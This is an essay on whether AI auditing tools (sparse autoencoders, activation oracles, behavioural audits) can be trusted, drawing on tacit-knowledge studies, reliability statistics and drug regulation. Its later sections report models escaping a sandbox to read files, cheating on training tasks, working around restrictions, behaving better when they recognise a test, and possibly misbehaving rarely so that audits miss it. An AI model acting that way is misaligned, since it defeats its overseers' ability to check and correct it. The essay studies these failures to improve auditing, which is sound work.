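Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson (2011), in "Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?", list five things a safety factor is meant to cover: loads higher than expected, materials weaker than expected, errors in the theory of how a part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often measure how loads and materials vary and put probabilities on them. They usually can't do this for the other three, so Doorn and Hansson conclude that probabilities can't fully replace safety factors.

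A factor of safety protects against an unknown way of failing only if the extra strength also happens to resist it. A steel column that would be crushed at 100 tonnes and has to carry 40 has a factor of safety of 2.5. But a slender column can also buckle, and the load at which it buckles falls with the square of its length. If that load is 300 tonnes at a length of 4 metres, it is 75 tonnes at 8 metres and 33 at 12. At 12 metres the column buckles under the 40 tonnes it has to carry, although its factor of safety against crushing is still 2.5. An engineer who had only used short columns would have no reason to suspect this from the numbers.

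Precautions can even create a new way to fail. Petroski retells a story from Galileo about a long marble column stored on a support at each end. Someone worried that it might snap in the middle and added a third support there. One of the end supports later sank, leaving that end unsupported, and the column broke over the new support.

SAE developers add margins too, usually by giving the dictionary many more features than they expect to need. On the protein model ESM3, making the dictionary four times larger did not compensate for leaving out mean subtraction, because most of the extra features were also dead.

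## Field studies of tacit skill

Margins and written rules leave out part of what engineers know. Flush riveting, for instance, took skill that nobody had fully written down. If AI safety tools also depend on such skill, a team could follow a published recipe exactly and still get poor results, without knowing whether the problem was the tool, the recipe or their own work. Sociologists have studied this problem by visiting laboratories and asking scientists how they learned to make their equipment work.

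They took the idea of tacit knowledge from the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) uses cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn counteracts the fall. The radius of the turn that balances a given lean is

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the lean. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Most cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and learning the formula would not teach a beginner to ride.

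### Building a laser from written instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories had learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each group to name others. He found no more when he sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, checked grant applications and searched citations. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

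None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

One reason was the length of a wire. The laser needs a pulse of current too short for an arc to form in the gas. A longer wire has more inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. If the rest of the circuit stays the same, four times the inductance makes the pulse about twice as long. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which shows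 the connections but not the distances between parts, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead would stop the laser from working.

Builders could also take too much care over something unimportant. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British group lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it could not machine them that precisely. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The developers did not understand the laser well enough to work out which details mattered. One of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

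Some of the missing knowledge was not tacit. Scientists at British universities saw other universities as competitors, and several admitted that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always shows that you have done something but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it.

Collins picked the laser because it would illustrate the argument well. It was new, so scientists had not learned the necessary skills as students, and it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. The study therefore shows that a written recipe can be incomplete without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens. Better instructions might also have helped. An American laboratory set out to follow a later article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. It first telephoned the authors, and after the call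 it decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

### The Russian sapphire measurements

Collins later followed a measurement that took Western physicists about 20 years to reproduce. The quality factor of a crystal, or Q, describes how long it rings after something sets it vibrating. The time it takes to lose half its amplitude is

t = Q ln 2 / (πf) ≈ 0.22 Q / f

where f is the number of vibrations per second. Physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors with a high Q, because these produce less noise. A team at Moscow State University had reported a Q of up to 400 million for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations per second, a crystal with that Q takes about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, which corresponds to less than 5 minutes.

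For *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins interviewed and observed a group at Glasgow University that was trying to repeat the result. In 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Over the next three weeks, the group tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal Checkhov had left behind, but the Q never rose above about 20 million. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work the group measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford on American sapphire, with no Russian present.

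The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread, and any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the surrounding air lowers the measured Q. Checkhov used a very short thread of fine silk, where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He also greased it, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some people in Glasgow turned out to have suitable skin, so the group recorded in its notebook whose grease was on each thread. The Russians had already published advice to use a fatty film, and had even suggested pork fat, but nobody could describe the right amount.

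Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by working together:

| Kind | Meaning | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Experts keep a trick to themselves, or a journal has no room for it | Accepting a weaker vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Keeping the thread very short |
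| Ostensive | People can demonstrate it but can't put it into words | How much grease to leave on the crystal |
| Unrecognised | Experts do something important without realising that it matters | Some details of the thread and clamp, before the team understood their effect |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences in their own language | None that Collins found |

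Several of the examples could go in more than one row, as Collins acknowledges.

The Glasgow group said they had mainly learned patience. Previously, if several runs gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it as the crystal's true value. But an energy leak can lower the measured Q by a similar amount in every run, so a wrong result can be repeatable. Checkhov would spend days making tiny adjustments before he believed a repeated result. A crystal can lose energy unnoticed in many ways but gain it in very few, so a high reading is much better evidence than a low one.

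Auditors who repeatedly fail to find a hidden objective may also be making the same mistake each time. The Glasgow group at least had a Russian result to aim for, but auditors of a new model don't know whether there is anything to find.

The Glasgow physicists came to trust the Russian result after a few days in Moscow, long before they had seen a high Q themselves. They trusted it partly because Checkhov could predict whether a change to the apparatus would improve the measurement, which is good evidence of skill, and partly because of their impression of his character, which is harder to assess. Their trust turned out to be justified, but sincere but mistaken people could have made the same impression. Contact with Moscow may not have been essential, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the result independently, using tungsten wire.

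### Nuclear weapons designers

Loss of skill matters more when people can no longer test the final product. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the historical record and interviewed weapons designers to find out how much of their knowledge was tacit. Manhattan Project physicists had expected designing the bomb to be the simple part. The two sociologists recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

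Designers later relied on computer programs that simplified the physics, and they adjusted these programs to match the results of past explosions. For a new design, they had to judge how far to trust the program's prediction. They learned this judgement by working for years alongside experienced designers, and they checked it against test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stops and no new generation learns these skills, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted to build them again would partly have to reinvent them.

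MacKenzie and Spinardi also point to countries that had a design to copy. Spies gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets did not test their copy until 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both countries needed much of that time to build reactors and produce plutonium. The designers' testimony also calls for some caution, because their laboratories wanted to continue testing, which gave them a reason to say that nothing could replace it. The general argument has still been influential. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

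### Fogbank

In the 2000s the United States discovered that it could not easily repeat part of its process for making Fogbank. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made the material in the 1980s and later dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began planning to make more.

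According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and almost all the staff who understood the process had left. The agency considered an alternative material that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop an alternative and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready.

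According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, described in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the cause was a missing impurity. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their version produced a purer material than the original. The original makers had not known that the warhead needed the impurity. The engineers then changed the process to put it back.

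Fogbank is therefore a more extreme case than the laser or the sapphire. Interviewing the retired staff would not have revealed the missing step, because they didn't know about it either. A visit to the old plant might not have helped, unless the visitors had taken its raw materials as well as its methods. Something similar happened on a small scale at Anthropic, when a bug in the code improved the team's SAEs and the results got worse after the team fixed it.

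In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe and attributed the trouble to building a new plant after experienced staff had retired. This is compatible with the Los Alamos account, since the agency could have kept the recipe as Fogbank's makers understood it, which did not include the impurity.

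Poor management also contributed to the delay. GAO found that the new plant started about a year late, leaving half the planned time to relearn the process, and that the NNSA made too little use of a small pilot plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised journalists for using Fogbank to cast doubt on the whole programme for maintaining old warheads, when GAO's findings suggested bad planning. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the recovery of Fogbank shows existing programmes are enough to keep the weapons reliable.

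Better records help. In a 2026 magazine article, Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that detailed production records from the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of thousands of weapons, inform its decisions decades later. But record keepers choose what to measure, and they may not measure an impurity that nobody thinks matters.

### Certifying warheads without test explosions

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in 1992. Its laboratories now assess warheads by inspecting old ones, running smaller experiments and simulating explosions on computers. They summarise the results with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each thing that must go right, they estimate a margin M, the distance between the value they expect and the lowest value that would work. They then divide it by the uncertainty U:

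Confidence ratio = M / U

Suppose the first stage of a warhead must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second. If the calculated release is 8 units and the total uncertainty is 1.5, the margin is 3 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. A ratio close to 1 would be a reason to worry.

This is more informative than a single factor of safety because it makes the laboratories state how uncertain they are. But the ratio would still be 2 if the warhead had an unknown flaw, because U covers only the uncertainties someone has thought to include. A National Research Council committee reviewed the method in 2009 and considered the framework sound. It warned, however, about effects that the simulations modelled crudely or left out, unknown problems, and too little attention to experiments that could check the models.

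In 2000, simulations at Los Alamos could not establish that the alternative material for the W76 would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests. By 2007, better simulations had given the laboratory more confidence in alternatives. When nobody can test the finished product, the cautious choice is to copy what worked, including any parts that nobody understands. Copying can be hard, though, and the engineers changed something important while trying to make the same Fogbank.

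Some weapons experts thought that repeated small changes would take old warheads too far from the tested designs, and wanted new designs or a return to testing. Many supporters of disarmament think the laboratories exaggerate such problems to protect their budgets. The weapons experts can cite Fogbank because production failed for a reason nobody had anticipated, and supporters of disarmament can cite it because the engineers solved the problem without a test explosion.

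Designers trained since 1992 have also never seen a full test of their own predictions. Most AI auditors are in a similar position when they look for hidden objectives, although they can get some practice on model organisms.

### Tacit skill in machine learning

There has been little comparable fieldwork on interpretability research. The closest evidence is about older tools that show which inputs influenced a model's prediction. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two of these tools and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The software worked, so their difficulty was in interpreting its output.

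Edward Raff measured how often written descriptions of machine learning methods are enough to reproduce them. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports that Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with about 64%. When Raff wrote to authors for help, about 85% of the attempts succeeded if they replied and about 4% if they didn't. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers or have sounder results, so their answers may not explain the whole difference. The sample was also limited to papers that interested one researcher. The overall success rate is still much higher than that of the TEA laser builders who worked from written sources, and Collins's studies could not supply this kind of figure.

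A more recent case is activation oracles, the question-answering tools that Szablewski and colleagues tried on their model organisms. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that these tools work on tasks far beyond those they were trained on. For example, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and an oracle could extract the word from the model's activations.

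Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried oracles on a range of safety tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda are interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, so the team were expert users. The oracles gave some useful answers on tasks close to their training but helped little on the safety tasks. The team also found it very hard to evaluate how well the oracles worked.

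The abstract of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a paper on the same work, reports that many of the answers were too vague to prove wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for them. Some apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion. An oracle is trained mostly to predict the words near a given activation, so it can work out the nearby text and paraphrase it. An auditor who already has the text learns nothing from this. The oracle is also a capable language model and can sometimes guess the answer without using the activations properly. A useful control would be to give an ordinary language model the question and the text, without the activations, and see whether it does as well.

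Jakkli and colleagues used oracles that the developers had released, so a badly built copy cannot explain their failure. They might have lacked some skill in choosing questions and activations, or the oracles might be poor at these tasks. A later project, *Building better activation oracles*, made the oracles much easier to use but only slightly more capable, which suggests lack of skill was not the main problem. A direct test would give the developers and an outside team the same unfamiliar models, some with planted flaws, and compare how many flaws each team found. If the developers did much better, they would know something that the release leaves out.

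### What shared code and weights leave out

Researchers can download an SAE or an oracle and run an exact copy, which avoids most of the problems that physicists had in building TEA lasers. The copy includes steps that the developers kept to themselves and steps whose importance they never recognised. Fogbank would have been much easier to repeat if the engineers could have copied the old process like a file, with its impurity included. But even an exact copy of code can behave differently on new software, as happened when a rounding change broke Adam.

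The difficulty returns when a team has to retrain the tool for a new model. The team must decide which settings to keep, but published settings usually leave out the values that failed. If the tool's developers never varied a setting, they may not know that it matters. Commercial models are harder still, because outsiders usually can't get their activations. The model developer's own staff then have to run the tool, and if they leave, their successors may have the same code but not know when to distrust its output.

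People also need skill to interpret a working tool's output. They have to decide whether a feature's description is accurate, whether an oracle's answer is specific enough to check, and how long to keep looking before concluding that there is nothing to find. They can't settle these questions with code, and the Glasgow group's early measurements show the risk of stopping too soon.

Collins suggests that scientists publish how hard a result was to get, which would take little extra work. In a made-up example in the sapphire paper, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about 7. An interpretability team could likewise report how many attempts it needed to find a planted objective, and how many other teams failed with the same tool. Without such figures, an auditor who finds nothing after a week can't tell whether a week is long enough.

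The signer of a safety claim also needs to know how skilled the people who used the tool were, because a detection rate achieved by the tool's developers may not apply to a less experienced team. Before the audit, the team could search a set of models without knowing which ones had planted flaws. If it missed most of the flaws, its failure to find any in the new model would be little evidence that there were none.

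## What repeated testing can establish

Suppose a team runs this trial before its audit and finds the flaw in every model that has one. How much the team can conclude depends mostly on how many models it searched. It can calculate this without knowing why the tool works, so testing is the obvious way to justify a tool built from unexplained tricks. Statisticians worked out how much such testing can establish long before SAEs existed, mainly for medicine and for the software that controls aircraft and nuclear power stations.

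### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a tool fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that fails 0.1% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For any n, the failure rate that gives a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

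A tester who sees no failures in n trials can use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. If a surgeon has done a new operation 30 times without a death, the death rate could still be nearly 10%. Three thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million such trials.

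The same reasoning gives a lower bound on a success rate, which *Rule of three and the Chebyshev inequality* (2023) puts at 1 − 3/n. If a detector catches all 50 model organisms in a test, its detection rate is probably at least 94%. One miss would lower the bound to about 91%. The team also has to try the detector on models without flaws, since a detector that flagged every model would catch all 50 too.

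A detection rate of 94% would be very useful. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and the detector never raises a false alarm. If it misses 6% of hidden objectives and finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.06) / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9) ≈ 0.7%

For comparison, the activation oracle that Szablewski and colleagues tested identified the quirk in only 16% of their copied organisms. A clean result from a tool with that detection rate would lower the 10% probability only to 8.5%.

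### Why tests can't show very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) covers software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls. The target for such software can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy running, or 340 years with a thousand running at once.

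Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix faults, but reaching such low failure rates this way also takes far too much testing. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 10,000, both fail on one in 100 million. But separate teams often find the same inputs difficult. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

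This matters for audits that combine several tools. If an SAE and a probe each miss 10% of hidden goals, together they might miss only 1% if their failures are independent. But if both fail on goals that have no direction of their own in the activations, they might miss the same 10%. Testing both tools on fifty model organisms would probably distinguish these cases, because the auditors would expect at most one joint miss in the first case and about five in the second. It would not justify multiplying the miss rates of six such tools to conclude that together they miss only one goal in a million.

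Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They note that if an assessor knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is only about even. Evidence from good engineering practice and from the system's structure can support a claim of higher reliability, but not of one failure in a billion hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

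AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers, because they can run many copies of a model at once and a test may take only minutes. Three million automated tests are probably affordable, but writing three million scenarios that really differ is much harder, and so is noticing every failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. This happened in one of thousands of trials by an outside tester. The tester then searched older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, so a record with no known failures can still include some that nobody noticed.

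### How a justified belief changes the result

The same clean record supports a much stronger claim if the assessor already has good reason to think the software has no faults. Such a belief can be reasonable, because a short program can be exactly right and software doesn't wear out. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how much the belief strengthens the claim. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo used this method in 2013 to find the smallest probability that a system's next m uses would all succeed, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes.

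Let θ be the justified probability that the software is fault-free, and q its failure rate if it isn't. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses all succeed is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses whichever value makes the result smallest. Take 3,000 clean tests followed by 3,000 uses, with θ = 90%. The worst q is about one failure in 4,200. Software that failed much more often would probably have failed during the tests, and software that failed much less often would probably get through the next 3,000 uses as well. With this q, faulty software passes the tests about 49% of the time and gets through both the tests and the uses about 24% of the time. The result is

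(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 97%

An assessor with no such belief might treat every failure rate as equally likely before testing, and would then get only 50%. The table gives the chance that every use succeeds after 3,000 clean tests. The last two columns show minimums.

| Number of uses | Every failure rate equally likely | 50% belief that the software is fault-free | 90% belief |
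|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 51% | 90% |

Understanding affects the calculation through θ. An assessor might reach 90% from a mathematical proof that the code is correct, or from a tested explanation of why the tool works, while running more tests of the same kind would get there very slowly. For a million uses, the 3,000 tests raise the 90% belief to only 90.2%. Nearly all the support for the claim comes from the reasons for the belief, so those reasons need at least as much checking as the tests.

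For an SAE or a probe, 90% would be very hard to justify. These tools make some errors even when they work as intended, so "fault-free" would have to mean something narrower, such as that there is no kind of hidden goal the tool always misses. Simon and colleagues' formula justifies a strong belief about a narrower question, whether features will be dead before training, but nobody has a comparable account of which goals an SAE can represent.

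If an assessor can't justify any belief beforehand, the guaranteed probability can be zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends this result against the complaint that it is too cautious, arguing that it shows which unfavourable possibilities the evidence hasn't ruled out. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues instead that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. For example, someone who compares a cautious bound for a new tool with a best estimate for an old one may keep the worse tool only because it has been tested more. This is a fair point about choosing between tools, but a developer who wants to justify releasing its own model has an interest in a high θ, so a method that makes it defend that number seems safer.

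When developers fix a fault, keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix made no difference is more conservative than restarting the count, according to a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright cited in the 2025 paper. A team that patches a detector after it misses a model organism should therefore still count the miss.

### Picking the best of many recipes

A test also overstates a tool's performance if the team used the test to choose the tool. Suppose a team tries 20 recipes for a detector, each of which is truly right 80% of the time, and scores each recipe on a separate sample of 100 cases. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

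√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.8 standard deviations too high, so the winner will appear to be about 87% accurate. It is no better than the other 19, and on new cases its expected score is 80%.

This problem can affect any trick. Chanin's comparison of four SAE variants, where the winner often changed with the random seed, is probably an example. The bias is larger when a team tries more recipes or uses smaller samples. In *Winner's Curse?* (2018), D. Sculley, Rahimi and two colleagues argued more generally that machine learning rewards researchers more for beating earlier methods than for finding out why a method works.

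The remedy is to test the winner once on fresh cases that played no part in choosing it. With 1,000 fresh cases, the measured accuracy should be within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. If the team then adjusts the recipe and tests it on the same cases again, those cases are no longer fresh. Model organisms take a lot of work to make, so teams will be tempted to reuse them. It would help if people outside the team made some of the organisms and withheld them until the recipe was final.

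### Fifty organisms may not be fifty cases

These calculations assume the cases are independent, and collections of model organisms often aren't. Szablewski and colleagues made 61 organisms but used only three different quirks across them. If a detector's success depended entirely on the quirk, catching all 61 would be no stronger evidence than catching three out of three, and the lower bound on its detection rate would be 37% instead of 95%. Their results show that the training method matters too. Counting each combination of quirk and method as one case gives 21 cases and a bound of 87%.

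Even a small doubt about independence can greatly reduce the lower bound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 50 organisms in a test are alike in whatever way affects the detector, so that it catches either all of them or none. A detector that catches only half of all hidden goals would then get a perfect score at least 5% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The lower bound falls from 94% to about 50%, and testing 500 organisms of the same kind would not raise it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors can include such doubts in the calculation instead of assuming independence. To reduce the doubt, a team needs more varied organisms or some understanding of which similarities between organisms affect the detector.

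### Tests that differ from real use

The cases also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. To audit Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model run about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 mostly hand-written scenarios. If some behaviour never appeared in 4,100 independent sessions, its rate in such sessions would probably be below 0.07%. If sessions based on the same scenario count as one case, the bound doubles. But Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios don't come from the distribution of real deployments, so neither figure bounds the rate in real use. The audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks, languages other than English, and models working together. Like an engineer's margin, the bound doesn't cover kinds of failure that the tests could not reveal.

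Even with perfectly realistic scenarios, 4,100 sessions would be too few to find very rare behaviour. An action that a model takes once in a million sessions has only a 0.4% chance of appearing in the audit, but would occur about ten times in ten million sessions of real use. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. A model might exploit it by misbehaving at random, but very rarely. To measure how well models can do this, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action 1% of the time, with 4,000 attempts in each of several settings. Mythos 5.1 never took the action unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for producing it. With that help, it took the action less than 1% of the time. Anthropic didn't find this comforting, because a rarer action is harder to catch.

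A test record covers only the models that the team tested, and new models can arrive quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), only ten weeks after the system card for its predecessor. Strictly, every count starts again at zero for the new model. Teams can carry over earlier results only if they have a reason to think that the models are alike in the ways that matter.

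Anthropic checked the tasks it uses to train models to operate a computer by testing whether older, less capable models could cheat on them. It did not recheck older tasks after improving this process. While training Mythos 5.1, it discovered that about half of the tasks either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The older models had been unable to find some of these openings.

### Models that recognise tests

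Because of evaluation awareness, tests can differ from real use even if the scenarios look the same to a person, and running more tests that the model recognises doesn't help. Anthropic faced both this problem and the lack of independence in October 2025. It withheld the full results of a set of tests from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card because the tests were all variants of three scenarios and the model had often written that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

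A model may silently recognise that it is being tested, so it isn't enough to count only the tests in which it says so. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates the model's activations into text. In one simulated conversation, the model spent months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the translated activations described the conversation as a graded exercise. The tool is hard to validate, so this is only suggestive evidence that the model recognised the test.

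cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports figures from the next system card. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's activations linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Removing 43% of 4,100 sessions would leave about 2,300, which would raise the upper bound only from 0.07% to 0.13%. This calculation is probably too optimistic. A model is likely to recognise the most extreme scenarios most easily, so the remaining sessions may include few of the situations that auditors care about most. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

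The size of the effect seems to vary between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

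peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial task. It still shows how misleading a small sample could be. Ten runs with the line would all be clean about 48% of the time, and ten runs without it under 2% of the time. Even the 34% may not be the rate in real use, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without the line. Suppressing the awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, may bring tests closer to real use, but then the conclusion depends on the steering as well.

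Monitoring a model after release avoids much of this sampling problem, because the cases are real uses and there can be millions of them. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, rare enough for an audit to miss. But monitoring can find a failure only once the model is in use, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

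## How medicine and cryptography approve methods they cannot fully explain

Drug regulators have approved many drugs whose effects nobody can fully explain, and cryptographers rely on ciphers that nobody has proved secure. Both fields have made serious mistakes by relying on such methods and changed their rules afterwards. Drug regulators also monitor products after release, partly because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects.

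### What US law requires of a drug

Since 1962, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect when used as the label directs. The definition doesn't mention how the drug works. The Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, quotes the definition in a draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A well-controlled study has to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation, usually by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a comparison.

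The 1962 law also covered drugs already on sale. Manufacturers got two years to produce evidence that they worked, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs because they seemed to work, so the review that followed was a large test of how far such experience can be trusted. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051, about a third of the total, not effective. Some of those 1,051 may have worked, since the verdict only meant that nobody had produced good evidence for them.

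Manufacturers can sell a drug without an explanation of how it works. On US labels, they describe the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, as unknown. They also describe the precise mechanism of levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, as unknown, and the precise mechanism of injected acetaminophen (paracetamol) as not established.

General anaesthesia has been used without a full explanation for even longer, since the dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in public in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton separately found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose an animal needs. Most researchers concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But some long-chain alcohols dissolve well in oil and don't anaesthetise, and in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics can act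 directly on a protein with no fat present. Researchers have since identified several of the proteins involved, but they still don't know exactly how the drugs produce unconsciousness. Anaesthetists have been able to use the drugs reasonably safely without knowing this because they watch each patient throughout the operation and can adjust the dose within minutes.

Most drugs don't give such quick feedback, so regulators rely on trials in the kind of patients who will take the drug. The U.S. Code (2020) lets a company and the FDA agree in writing on a trial's design and size. Once testing begins, the FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific issue comes up. This makes it harder for either side to choose a convenient test after seeing the results. Approval applies to a stated dose and use, although doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes.

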